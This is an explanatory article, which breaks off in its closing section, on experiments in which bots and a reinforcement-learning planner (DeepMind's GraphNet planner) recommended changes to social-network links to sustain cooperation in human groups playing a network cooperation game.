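# Using deep reinforcement learning to scaffold cooperation in human groups

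## The cooperation game and earlier experiments on changing who is linked to whom

In 2023 Kevin McKee and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. In their experiment, groups of people played a cooperation game, and a neural network advised some of the groups each round on who should be linked to whom. Cooperation rose in those groups and fell in the comparison groups.

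The experiment grew out of about a decade of work in which social scientists placed volunteers on small artificial social networks, let them choose whether to help their neighbours, and varied how much choice they had over who those neighbours were. Much of that work suggested that the way to restore failing cooperation is to help people get away from those who do not cooperate. The program that McKee and colleagues trained was more lenient towards these defectors.

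### The game and the price of a link

The network cooperation game is a repeated game in which each member of a group is linked to some of the others, called neighbours. In every round, each player either cooperates, paying a cost for each neighbour so that each neighbour receives a larger benefit, or defects, paying and giving nothing. The choice applies to all of a player's neighbours, so nobody can help one and refuse another. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, set the cost at 0.05 US dollars per neighbour and the benefit at 0.10. "Cooperator" and "defector" here describe only what a player did in the latest round, which can change from round to round.

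A player with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 0.30 from them whatever the player does. Cooperating costs 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 and leaves 0.10, while defecting leaves the full 0.30. In general, a player with *k* neighbours, of whom *c* cooperate, earns 0.10*c* − 0.05*k* by cooperating and 0.10*c* by defecting. Cooperating never earns more within a single round, because its cost depends only on how many neighbours the player has. Yet every 0.05 a player spends gives a neighbour 0.10, so the group does best when everyone cooperates. The player with four neighbours then earns 0.20 a round, compared with nothing if everyone defects. This conflict between individual and group interests is known as a social dilemma.

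Since the experiments turn on adding and removing links, it helps to work out what one link is worth per round to the player who has it:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Player defects | +0.10 | 0 |

Anyone gains from a link to a cooperator. A link to a defector costs a cooperator money but costs another defector nothing. People's choices of links roughly follow these incentives. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (Zhu, 2026) re-analysed a game with 1,462 participants and the same two-to-one ratio of benefit to cost. Among players who decided quickly whether to cooperate, cooperators accepted 92.5% of possible links to other cooperators but only 18.6% of those to defectors. Defectors who decided quickly were much less selective, accepting 90.1% of possible links to cooperators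 and 62.5% of those to other defectors.

Making or breaking links during the game is called rewiring. In economics, a social planner is a player who sets the rules of exchange for the others (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025, *Deep mechanism design*). In the network game, the planner is a person or program that sees the whole group and recommends changes to its rules or links. McKee and colleagues' neural network, the GraphNet planner, is one example. Assortative mixing is the tendency of cooperators to be linked to cooperators and defectors to defectors. A core–periphery structure is a network with a densely linked centre and an edge whose members have few links, mostly to the centre. A group can have assortative mixing without a core–periphery structure, for example if cooperators and defectors form two separate clusters with no common centre.

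### Letting players drop their neighbours

When players cannot choose their neighbours, cooperation tends to fade. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested whether letting players change their links would stop the decline in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. Nearly 800 people, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, played in groups that averaged 20 people, with a fifth of all possible links in place at the start. Players who cooperated gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 100. Each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, so players could not plan around a known last round.

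The groups differed in how much control players had over their links. In one condition the links never changed, and in another the experimenters reshuffled them at random every round. In a "viscous" condition the software picked 10% of all pairs after each round, and in a "fluid" condition 30%. One player in each chosen pair learned what the other had just done and could then break their link or, if they had none, make one. Cooperation held up only in the fluid groups, where players could change their links most often, and decayed in the other three conditions.

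In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) studied 1,529 people in 90 networks and found that cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate, which they called a "Goldilocks" effect.

The usual explanation for the fluid groups is that losing links punishes defectors. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) argues that networks matter for cooperation because people can punish a defector by removing a connection, so cooperation may thrive wherever that threat is real. The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) adds that making or keeping a link with a cooperator is a reward. Both points follow from the table above, since a defector who loses a cooperating neighbour loses 0.10 a round.

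Rand told the Harvard Gazette for *Nice guys can finish first* (2011) that players who began as defectors were twice as likely to turn cooperative after others had shunned them. He took this as a kind of internal discipline within the group. The figure is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of rejection, because a player who loses a neighbour also has one fewer person to pay for, which makes cooperating cheaper.

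Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found signs of a different motive when they reanalysed the same data, in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, to see whether players copy their neighbours. Defection spread from neighbour to neighbour in every kind of network. In the fluid groups, defectors were fairly likely to switch to cooperating whatever their neighbours were doing, although when all rounds were pooled, having more cooperating neighbours still raised the odds of a switch in every condition. Jordan and colleagues suspected that these players wanted to attract new partners. If so, the prospect of gaining links helps keep a fluid network cooperative, and a defector whom everyone has cut off for good has less of this incentive to switch.

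### Bots that offered links

Shirado and Christakis asked whether a few well-meaning participants could steer a group's rewiring from within. They used bots, simple programs that took part in the game as players. Unlike a social planner, each bot knew only its own surroundings. It could not change a link between two people, but it could offer one of them the chance to do so.

The main experiment had 896 people in 56 groups of 16, with eight groups in each condition. Each person started with one dollar and links to about four of the other 15. The game ran for 30 rounds, but the players did not know the number. After each round, the software picked about six of the 120 pairs (5%) and let one member of each pair make or break the link after seeing what the other had just done. The other member could not block the change, even when it created a new link.

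In the conditions with bots, 16 bots joined the group, one attached to each person. The bots that made offers always cooperated, and every round each gave its human neighbour one extra chance to change a link with another person, which the neighbour could decline. This raised the share of pairs that could rewire from 5% to 16% under every rule the bots followed. Under the random rule, a bot picked the other person without regard to behaviour. Under the "engaged" rule, it offered a new link to someone who had just cooperated, so that a defector might gain a cooperating neighbour and start cooperating. Under the "disengaged" rule, it offered the chance to cut an existing link to someone who had just defected.

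| Condition | Cooperating in the first round | Cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random offers | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offers of links to cooperators ("engaged") | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offers to cut links to defectors ("disengaged") | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Random offers were enough to stop the decline, which fits what Rand and colleagues had found about frequent rewiring. Bots that made no offers and simply set a good example by cooperating every round left the usual decline more or less as it was. So did bots that played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the neighbour's previous move.

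The engaged and disengaged groups had the same number of extra chances to rewire, but their final cooperation levels differed by almost 48 percentage points. The disengaged groups happened to start with the lowest cooperation, so a little of their rise may be a drift back towards the average, but they finished well above the 68.2% average starting level across the groups. Shirado and Christakis modelled every player's individual choices and found that the disengaged rule did better than each of the alternatives (p < 0.001). They knew of no earlier intervention that had raised cooperation in such a group above its starting level, rather than just keeping it from falling.

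Shirado and Christakis estimated that a person was less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbours, and more likely when a greater number or share of those neighbours cooperated. This helps explain why introducing defectors to cooperators does so much harm. Consider a cooperator with four neighbours, one of whom defects. Cutting the link to the defector favours cooperation, because the three remaining neighbours all cooperate and the cost of cooperating drops from 0.20 to 0.15. Adding a second defector instead makes cooperation less likely, because only three of the five neighbours cooperate and the cost rises to 0.25.

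By their estimates, gaining or losing a *cooperating* neighbour matters much less, because having one more cooperator encourages cooperation about as much as having one more neighbour discourages it. So each time a bot introduces a defector to a cooperator, the defector's behaviour hardly changes and the cooperator's gets worse, which leaves the group worse off.

The same data supported excluding defectors in other ways. Cooperators formed clusters and came to earn more than defectors only under the disengaged rule. Cutting links at first left people in these groups with fewer neighbours and so fewer chances to help anyone, but by the last round they had as many links as people in the groups without bots. In a further condition, Shirado and Christakis told players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, and the rule still worked. They described the process as decentralised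 ostracism and saw it as an advantage that it needed no central authority with a view of the whole group.

Their second experiment cut the intervention down to one bot with five links, in eight new groups of 16 people. This bot followed a mixed rule:

- If a neighbour of the bot had just defected, the bot dropped that neighbour and linked itself to a cooperator chosen at random.
- If the neighbour had cooperated but had a link to a defector, the bot suggested cutting that link.
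- If the neighbour had cooperated and everyone around that neighbour had too, the bot offered a link to one more cooperator.

Cooperation again held up far better than in the groups without bots (p < 0.001). The bot gradually moved to the edge of the network as the people around it kept cooperation going among themselves. By the later rounds, more than half of its interventions were offers of new links to cooperators, the kind of offer that had wrecked cooperation in the first experiment. Shirado and Christakis credit the bot's ability to fit its action to the situation. The two experiments also seem to differ in who received these offers. In the first, defectors received them too, whereas the single bot made them only to cooperators with no defectors around them. Because it never introduced a defector to a cooperator, its success leaves open whether such introductions could ever help cooperation.

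Shirado and Christakis acknowledged that the setting was highly stylised and that they had not varied the payoffs or the group size. They had also written every rule by hand. They suggested that bots might do better if they adapted more flexibly to both the individual and the group, and mentioned deep learning as one way to do this.

### A cooperative core that nobody planned

People can also form a cooperative cluster without bots or a planner. Sohn, Choi and Ahn (2012), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, observed this among 150 volunteers at Korea University in Seoul, in four sessions of 35 to 40 people. Players had more freedom than in the network cooperation game. In each of 20 rounds, a player could propose links to as many as 20 others, and could cooperate with one partner while defecting on another. A link formed only if both sides proposed it.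 Each additional link cost more than the last, which kept anyone from linking to everybody.

Cooperation started at about 54% of choices, rose over most of the game, and fell to 21% in the final round, which everyone knew was the last. Cooperation rose mainly because players could choose their partners. Cooperators stayed with partners who cooperated and dropped those who defected rather than forgiving them. Defectors tended to leave even cooperative partners to find new ones to exploit. Links between two cooperators survived to the next round 96% of the time, compared with 21% for links between a cooperator and a defector and 14% for links between two defectors.

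The network developed assortative mixing with a core–periphery structure. To measure this structure, Sohn and colleagues removed the players with no links, then those left with one, then those left with two, and so on. Players removed later were nearer the core. The association between cooperating and being near the core grew stronger until close to the end. Defectors earned more in the early rounds, when there were still plenty of cooperators to exploit. Cooperators later overtook them because they had many links that benefited both sides, while defectors had few links and mostly met defection in return.

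It is harder to tell how many people changed their behavior. Players' choices changed little from one round to the next, with a correlation of 0.85 between adjacent rounds. The cooperation rate also counts choices, not people, so a cooperator with six links has three times the weight of a defector with two. The rate can rise as cooperators gain partners, even if no defector starts cooperating. Shirado and Christakis counted people, so the rise in their disengaged groups is better evidence that some defectors changed.

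Sohn and colleagues report that early defectors in the Korean experiment who later wanted to cooperate often failed to get into the core, because many of the cooperators were already locked into links with one another. This closed core protected the cooperators and made defection unprofitable, but it also shut out people who were ready to stop defecting.

Zhu calls this the "problem of segregation" and thinks the disengaged rule encourages it. Segregation is unfair to reciprocators, who cooperate when their neighbours do and defect when their neighbours defect. A reciprocator may defect early because they happened to start among defectors, and exclusion then removes the cooperating neighbours who might have led them to cooperate. Even in Shirado and Christakis's most successful condition, about three people in each group of 16 were still defecting in the last round.

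## How the planner was trained on simulated players

McKee and colleagues had a program find its own rule by reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error, whereas Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' rules by hand. In the standard account (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the game, so an action that lowers the reward now can still be good if it raises later rewards by more.

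McKee and colleagues used a neural network because the problem has too many states for a program to keep a table of the best action for each one, as it could in a very small problem. A group of 16 has 120 pairs, each linked or not, and 16 players who each cooperated or defected, which gives 2^136 states, or about 10^41. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and it can apply what it learned in one state to similar states that did not come up in training.

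### Why the planner did not learn on people

The planner learned by trial and error, which takes many rounds of play. McKee and colleagues trained it for up to 50 million rounds in a single run, nearly 30,000 times the total of 1,680 rounds across all groups in Shirado and Christakis's main experiment. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, where they trained a planner to share out money in an investment game. They judged that training on live participants would be "prohibitively costly and time-consuming".

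Both teams used simulated players. McKee and colleagues needed people only to provide data for the simulation and to test the finished planner.

### What happens in one round

Each simulated player first cooperates or defects. The planner then receives information on who is linked to whom and what everyone just did. It recommends that some pairs make a link and that others break one. The players accept or refuse, and the next round starts with the updated links.

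The planner can recommend changes but cannot force them. The kinds of recommendations that players usually refuse achieve little, and the planner can learn this because refusals affect what happens to the group.

### A network that takes a graph as its input

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of nodes joined by edges. Here the nodes are players and the edges are links. The network processes the graph by message passing, in which each node repeatedly updates a list of numbers (its state) using information from other nodes. In outline, one step is:

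- message from player *j* to player *i* = *f*(state of *j*, state of *i*, the link between them)
- new state of *i* = *g*(old state of *i*, sum of all messages to *i*)

Training sets the weights inside *f* and *g*. The GraphNet planner performs two of these steps. When messages travel along links, the first step gives a player's node information about its neighbours, and the second adds information about the neighbours' neighbours. That is enough to distinguish a defector whose neighbours belong to a cooperative cluster from one whose neighbours are surrounded by defectors.

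The planner uses the same *f* and *g* for every player, so the order in which the nodes are listed doesn't matter (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018, *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*). Whatever it learns about a defector with four cooperating neighbours applies to any player in that position. A plain network that took the players as a numbered list would have to learn this separately for player 3 and player 12.

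The GraphNet planner outputs a set of probabilities for the recommendations it could make and a single number, its prediction of the reward still to come in the game.

The planner has no memory of earlier rounds, so it can't distinguish a player who has defected ten times in a row from one who has just defected for the first time if both have the same position in the network. The links preserve some history, since a player whom others have been dropping will have fewer of them. Tacchetti and colleagues point out one advantage of this design for a similar planner, which is that a policy that depends only on the present is easier to describe and explain.

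### Learning from rounds that go better than expected

McKee and colleagues trained the network with a method called advantage actor–critic. The actor is the part that produces the recommendation probabilities, and the critic is the part that predicts future reward. In Murphy's basic version, learning goes as follows:

1. The critic predicts the total reward to come from the current state.
2. The actor draws its recommendations at random according to its probabilities, so it sometimes tries unlikely ones.
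3. The round plays out and the planner receives a reward.
4. The critic makes a new prediction from the state the group is now in.
5. The program calculates the advantage, which is the reward plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction.
6. If the advantage is positive, the program changes the weights to make those recommendations more likely in similar states. If it is negative, it makes them less likely.
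7. The program also corrects the critic, moving its old prediction towards the reward plus the new prediction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic first predicts 10, the round brings a reward of 1.5, and the critic then predicts 9.2. The advantage is 1.5 + 9.2 − 10 = 0.7, so the round went better than expected. (Many versions also multiply the new prediction by a discount factor slightly below 1, which gives less weight to rewards further off.)

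Subtracting the old prediction matters because a group full of cooperators earns a lot whatever the planner recommends. Without the subtraction, even a harmful recommendation to such a group would be followed by a large reward and look good. The method is still slow because it scores all the recommendations in a round, good and bad, with a single number, so it takes many rounds to tell which ones helped.

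The reward combined the players' capital (the money they had built up) with a measure of recommendation quality. The paper's main text does not give the exact formula, so readers cannot tell from it how much each part shaped the final policy.

The capital part alone gives a reason not to isolate defectors. At the payoffs Shirado and Christakis used, a link between two cooperators adds 0.10 a round to the group's total, a link between a cooperator and a defector adds 0.05, and a link between two defectors adds nothing. Cutting a cooperator's link to a defector therefore lowers the group's income at once, and is worthwhile only if it leads to enough extra cooperation later.

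### The simulated players

Each simulated player had a disposition, a number drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve), which made it more or less inclined to cooperate throughout. Its chance of cooperating in a given round also depended on the size of its neighbourhood, the number of neighbours who had cooperated and the share who had. These are the same features that mattered in Shirado and Christakis's estimates. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve, turned the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

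- *x* = intercept + disposition + *a* × (neighbours) + *b* × (cooperating neighbours) + *c* × (share cooperating)
- chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A player accepted a recommendation with one of four further probabilities, depending on the situation. McKee and colleagues fitted all these numbers to the behaviour of people in the comparison conditions, who played without the GraphNet planner.

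An example with invented coefficients shows what a planner could learn from such players. The intercept and disposition are 0, *a* = −0.2, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 3.

| Neighbours | Of whom cooperate | *x* | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 94% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | −0.8 | 31% |

A defector with four defecting neighbours has a 31% chance of cooperating next. If the planner manages to replace those neighbours with three cooperators, each of whom already has three cooperating neighbours, the defector's chance rises to 94%, a gain of 63 percentage points. Each of the three cooperators now has one defector among four neighbours and drops from 94% to 85%, a combined loss of about 26 points. The group can therefore expect more cooperation in the next round than if the planner had left the defector alone.

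If the planner links the same defector to ten such cooperators instead of three, the defector's chance of cooperating still rises, to 88%, but the ten cooperators each lose about 8.5 points and the group ends up worse off. With these coefficients, the best place for a defector is a small neighbourhood of cooperators, because the defector becomes more likely to cooperate and only a few cooperators become less likely to.

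Shirado and Christakis found that introducing defectors to cooperators did harm, but their engaged bots only added links. Most of the benefit in the example comes from also removing links to defecting neighbours, so the two results don't conflict.

The result depends on the coefficients and on the players' dispositions. If the coefficient on the share of cooperating neighbours is 0.5 instead of 3, the defector's gain from the three cooperators almost exactly cancels their combined loss. At the original coefficients, a player with a disposition of −3 has only a 43% chance of cooperating, even among three cooperators. The planner cannot observe dispositions, and without a memory it cannot use past rounds to identify the stubborn defectors.

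The fitted link between having cooperating neighbours and cooperating may partly reflect the fact that people inclined to cooperate attract such neighbours. The disposition term should absorb part of this effect, but any remainder would make the simulated players easier to turn into cooperators than real ones.

### Thirty runs and one policy

McKee and colleagues ran the training 30 times. The runs arrived at similar policies, and the team picked one to test with people. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results depending on chance events early in training, so the similarity suggests that the policy did not depend much on chance. However, comparing the runs cannot expose mistakes in the simulation, because all 30 learned from the same kind of simulated player.

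Such mistakes can be serious because training reinforces any action that earns reward in the simulation, even one that works only because the simulation is wrong. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme case. Its simulators were trained on recordings that contained no falls. Policies trained in some of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes outside the simulator.

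Training a planner for human groups poses a version of this difficulty that Tacchetti and colleagues call a paradox. Researchers need a good model of people to train the planner, but they can't observe how people respond to the planner until they have trained it. McKee and colleagues' data came from people playing under other conditions, so a planner that builds unusual neighbourhoods relies on the equation where the least data supports it.

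Still, fitting simulated players to human data seems better than assuming that people maximise their earnings. In their investment game, Koster and colleagues compared a planner trained on imitations of people with one trained on self-interested "rational" players. When new participants tried both, 57.2% preferred the planner trained on imitations. The other planner paid the richest player so little that this player soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off. When players started with equal sums, however, the two planners did about equally well.

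### What the simulated players leave out

The equation for cooperating uses only a player's disposition and current neighbourhood, so it cannot represent a grudge. If a person accepts a recommended link to a defector who keeps defecting, the person may well start to distrust the planner and refuse its next recommendation. A simulated player in the same situation accepts the next recommendation with the same probability as before.

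In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) built more elaborate simulated players, using neural networks with a memory of earlier rounds to imitate people sharing a common pool of resources. Their simulations closely matched the results with real groups, even for an allocation rule missing from the data used to build them. The team later retrained the simulated players on data from people who had experienced the more successful planners, then trained a new planner on these players. This is one way to resolve the paradox, but it requires many more participants.

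A simple simulation can still be good enough. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from simulated users how to ask clarifying questions. Real users answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a pattern the simulation's model of impatience was not built to capture. The training nevertheless carried over usefully to people.

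People could also game the planner, which is a different problem because they would be reacting to the policy itself. A player may notice that defectors tend to receive cooperating neighbours. With three such neighbours, the player earns twice as much by defecting as by cooperating, and so has reason to keep defecting for as long as the planner keeps supplying cooperators. In the invented example, a simulated player in that position cooperates 94% of the time and never learns to exploit the planner. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that planners trained this way are not guaranteed to withstand strategic participants.

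*The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people behaved more selfishly when some of the other players were artificial. The effect may be weaker with a planner that only gives advice and doesn't play. It probably also takes time to appear, because someone playing one short game with an unfamiliar planner has few past recommendations to resent and little chance to learn its habits and exploit them.

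## What happened when the planner advised human groups

McKee and colleagues tested the policy on 768 people in 48 groups of 16. They recruited and paid the players through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each group played the network cooperation game for 15 rounds. The players did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to defect in the last one, as many players in Seoul had done.

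Players in the static groups kept the same neighbours throughout. Some groups received random recommendations about which links to change between rounds. Others followed cooperative clustering, a hand-written rule that first separates defectors from cooperators and then links cooperators to one another. The GraphNet planner advised the rest. Averaged across the conditions, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start, or about 11 in each group of 16.

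| Condition | Groups | Cooperating at the end | Cooperators per group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static links | 11 | 42.8% | 6.8 |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% | 9.1 |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 | 61.2% | 9.8 |
| GraphNet planner | 13 | 77.7% | 12.4 |

Cooperation ended 35 percentage points higher in the planner's groups than in the static groups, mostly because the planner prevented a decline. In the static groups, cooperation fell about 27 points below the average starting level, while in the planner's groups it ended about 8 points above that level, or little more than one extra cooperator per group. Groups given only random recommendations ended 14 points above the static groups.

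Cooperative clustering ended only 4 points above random advice. That gap could easily be chance, because members of a group react to one another, so the comparison is between 11 groups and 13 rather than hundreds of independent people. The planner's 16.5-point lead over clustering is less likely to be chance.

### What the planner recommended

The planner's advice depended heavily on whether the two players in a pair had just cooperated or defected. It nearly always recommended a link between two cooperators, and it always recommended breaking a link between two defectors. In the early rounds it recommended linking defectors to cooperators, but later it recommended breaking more of these links.

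Breaking up pairs of defectors is the least conspicuous of these habits, but it may have contributed a good deal to cooperation. With the invented coefficients used earlier to illustrate the simulated players, a defector with six neighbours, three of whom cooperate, has a 65% chance of cooperating next. Removing the links to the three other defectors raises that chance to 94%. It also leaves each of those three with one fewer defecting neighbour, without giving any cooperator a new one or reducing the group's income.

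It is more puzzling that the planner's treatment of mixed pairs changed over time. Zhu describes the planner as taking players' history into account, but it has no memory. It could still have received indirect information about a player's past, because defecting among cooperators reveals more about a player than defecting among defectors.

Suppose, again with the invented coefficients, that half the players have an average disposition and half are stubborn, with a disposition of −3. Among four defectors, an average player defects 69% of the time and a stubborn one 98%, so a player who defects there has a 59% chance of being stubborn, which is close to even. Among three cooperators, an average player defects only 6% of the time and a stubborn one 57%, so a player who defects there has about a 90% chance of being stubborn.

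As the planner moves defectors next to cooperators, those who are open to persuasion switch, so the remaining defectors are increasingly people who won't. Cutting them off then loses few potential converts and protects their neighbours. This explanation is inferred from how the simulated players work, not measured, but real people do seem to differ in how readily they switch. In the game that Zhu re-analysed, defectors who took about 2.7 times as long to decide (one unit of log decision time) had 44% higher odds of cooperating in the next round.

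### A cooperative core, and defectors who still earned well

The advice produced a core–periphery structure in which cooperators made up 96.7% of the core. That figure partly reflects the planner's policy, because repeatedly linking cooperators and cutting links between defectors will build a dense core of cooperators whether or not the core makes anyone more cooperative.

A similar core had formed without a planner in Seoul, where it shut out defectors who wanted to reform. The core that formed under the planner was easier to enter, at least in principle. Once a player on the edge cooperated for one round, the planner would nearly always recommend linking that player to other cooperators, whatever the player had done before.

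Inequality stayed low, and the defectors' average payoff never fell below the cooperators', even though the players on the edge had few links. When the benefit is twice the cost, as in Shirado and Christakis's game, a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours receives 0.80, pays 0.40 and keeps 0.40. A defector, who pays nothing, earns the same with only four cooperating neighbours. If the cooperators in the core have only cooperating neighbours, defectors with at least half as many cooperating neighbours earn at least as much.

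The planner's groups cooperated at a high rate even though cooperators did not earn more than defectors. This counts against the familiar explanation that rewiring works by making cooperation more profitable. In Seoul, and in the groups with Shirado and Christakis's "disengaged" bots, cooperators did come to earn more, so players who cared only about money had some reason to start cooperating. In the planner's groups, many players were presumably responding to how their neighbours treated them, as the equation for the simulated players assumes.

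Still, a defector who loses two cooperating neighbours earns 0.20 less each round and may well notice, even while earning more than the average cooperator. The comparison of averages therefore rules out a general penalty for defecting, but individual players may have changed their behaviour after losing links.

### Three further planners

McKee and colleagues ran three follow-up experiments to find out which parts of the policy mattered.

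Fourteen groups received advice from the encouragement planner, a simple rule that the researchers wrote to imitate the GraphNet planner. The rule's chance of recommending that a cooperator and a defector break their link rose from 4.8% to 72.2% over the game. These groups did about as well as the 13 groups advised by the GraphNet planner. With so few groups, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but a large one is unlikely.

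Running the policy therefore does not require a neural network, although the researchers wrote the rule by observing what one had learned. The encouragement planner also makes the leniency easier to see. At the start, it left alone about 19 in 20 of the links it considered between cooperators and defectors. Leaving a link in place needs nobody's consent, whereas cooperators are hard to persuade to form new links with defectors. In Zhu's data, they turned down most of the defectors they had the chance to accept.

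The other two follow-ups tested whether the GraphNet planner's groups had cooperated more simply because their networks had become denser, since the planner changed how many neighbours people had as well as who they were. In 12 groups, a planner produced a similar density but ignored what players had chosen. In 13 more, a planner recommended as many links as possible. Cooperation fell in both sets of groups.

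The payoffs explain why the planner that maximised links failed. If it succeeded completely, each of the 16 players would have 15 neighbours. If 11 players cooperated, then at Shirado and Christakis's prices each cooperator would pay 0.75 and receive 1.00, keeping 0.25, while each defector would keep 1.10. Everyone would also have almost the same neighbours, so cooperators could not have more cooperative neighbours than defectors.

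These two experiments rule out density as a sufficient explanation. They provide much less evidence about leniency, because neither density planner responded to players' choices at all. The planners didn't favour links between cooperators, break up pairs of defectors, or change their treatment of mixed pairs as the game went on. Any or all of these omissions could have caused the decline.

A sharper test would change only how often the encouragement planner recommends breaking mixed pairs. One version could recommend it 72.2% of the time from the first round. If that version did as well as the original, the early leniency would be unnecessary. Another version could stay at 4.8% to the end, to test whether the later cuts are necessary.

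### Leniency or exclusion

Without that test, the case for leniency rests mainly on the comparison with cooperative clustering. Both policies linked cooperators to one another. The most visible difference was that clustering immediately separated defectors from cooperating neighbours, while the planner waited. But the planner also broke up pairs of defectors, and it linked cooperators without waiting for the separation to be complete. Any of these differences may explain the 16.5 points.

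The failure of Shirado and Christakis's "engaged" bots is weak evidence against the planner's approach, because those bots only added links. People in these groups gained neighbours, which made cooperating more expensive. In this respect the bots were closer to the planner that maximised links than to the GraphNet planner.

*Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence against leniency. Participants played a similar game in groups of 12 and could see each other's last five actions. In some groups, the action that others saw was not always the one the player had intended. This uncertainty made people give defectors the benefit of the doubt. Where links could change often, players became less likely to drop someone with a poor record and more likely to propose a link to such a person. Defectors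 stayed linked to cooperators, clusters of cooperators failed to form, and cooperation fell.

Leniency cannot fully explain that fall in cooperation. Cooperation dropped just as clearly in the groups whose links changed slowly, where the uncertainty had at most a marginal effect on leniency. The uncertainty also made players less likely to retaliate by defecting, and people with good records were tempted to defect because others could not tell whether they had meant to. No one in these groups decided how many cooperators each defector should be linked to, or broke up pairs of defectors. Gallo and colleagues give good reason to doubt that indiscriminate leniency helps, but the planner's leniency was selective and had a time limit.

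Exclusion also has limits. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) had pairs of programs learn by trial and error whether to cooperate with each other and whether to stay linked. Neither program earned anything while the link was broken. When the researchers fixed one program to always cooperate, its partner learned to exploit it, unless the two could reconsider the link at every step. When they could, the cooperator learned to seek the link 63.4% of the time after its partner cooperated and 39.9% of the time after its partner defected, and cooperation recovered.

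Next the researchers instead had one program always cut the link after a defection and restore it after cooperation, but let it learn whether to cooperate itself. Mutual cooperation never became established, because both programs soon learned to defect, leaving no cooperation for the rule to reinforce. Ueshima and colleagues conclude that ostracism reinforces existing cooperation but does not create it.

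The simulation only weakly supports reading the planner's timing in the same way, with leniency first winning people over and exclusion then protecting the gains. About 70% of the people in McKee and colleagues' groups cooperated from the start, so there was already plenty of cooperation for exclusion to protect in the first round. The simulation also had only two programs, so one that cut a link had no other partner, whereas a person in a group of 16 could replace a defector with a cooperator.

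### Why clustering did worse than the disengaged bots

Exclusion had worked far better in Shirado and Christakis's experiment. Groups with their disengaged bots finished at 79.4% cooperation, slightly above the GraphNet planner and 18 points above cooperative clustering. If McKee and colleagues had tested the disengaged rule itself, the planner might not have performed best. The two experiments differ in many ways, so the explanations below are inferences from their designs.

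Some of the gap probably comes from differences other than the rules. Random offers also did better in the earlier experiment, ending at 68.1% against 57.0% here. Since the random conditions differ by 11 points, compared with the full gap of 18, something about the setting or the participants must have made cooperation easier to sustain with the bots. The earlier experiment recruited players from Amazon Mechanical Turk instead of Prolific, and its games lasted 30 rounds instead of 15. The extra rounds matter for a rule that starts by thinning out the network and needs time to rebuild it.

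The rewiring rate is another possible explanation. With the bots, 16% of pairs could change each round. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* explains that when links change too slowly, people keep many of them, including links to defectors, and when links change too fast, defectors reattach themselves as quickly as cooperators can drop them. The same rule could therefore do well at one rate and badly at another.

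The bots may have mattered more than the earlier experiment suggests. When all the other players had dropped a defector, that player still had one neighbour, a bot that always cooperated. With the invented coefficients, such a player has a 95% chance of cooperating next. Links to bots were not enough alone, since cooperative bots that made no offers did not stop the decline. Combined with the cutting of links, though, they would have left excluded defectors in tiny, entirely cooperative neighbourhoods, much like those the GraphNet planner could create at the edge of its network. Under cooperative clustering, an excluded defector had no bot as a neighbour.

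The disengaged bots also made their offers to everybody, including defectors, who could use them to drop other defectors. Shirado and Christakis thought this was one way the rule turned defectors into cooperators. Cooperative clustering, by contrast, aims to separate defectors from cooperators. If it left the defectors linked to one another, they would have kept seeing their neighbors defect, with little to prompt a change.

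On this reading, "exclusion" can mean either leaving defectors together or separating them from each other. The disengaged bots and the GraphNet planner both separated them, which may be why their results were within two points of each other, even though the bots' rule looks strict and the planner's policy looks lenient.

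## What the result means for AI that helps people cooperate

The GraphNet planner is one of several programs that researchers have trained to shape how people interact. These planners differ in what they control, who chose their goal and whether the people affected endorsed them. The GraphNet planner controls fairly little, since it can only recommend changes to the links between players. McKee and colleagues chose its goal, a mix of the players' earnings and the quality of the recommendations. Each group played under only one condition, so no player could compare planners and choose one.

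### Planners that share out money

Koster and colleagues made the players' approval the goal of the "Democratic AI" they built in 2022. In their investment game, four players received coins each round and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the planner divided it among them. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10.

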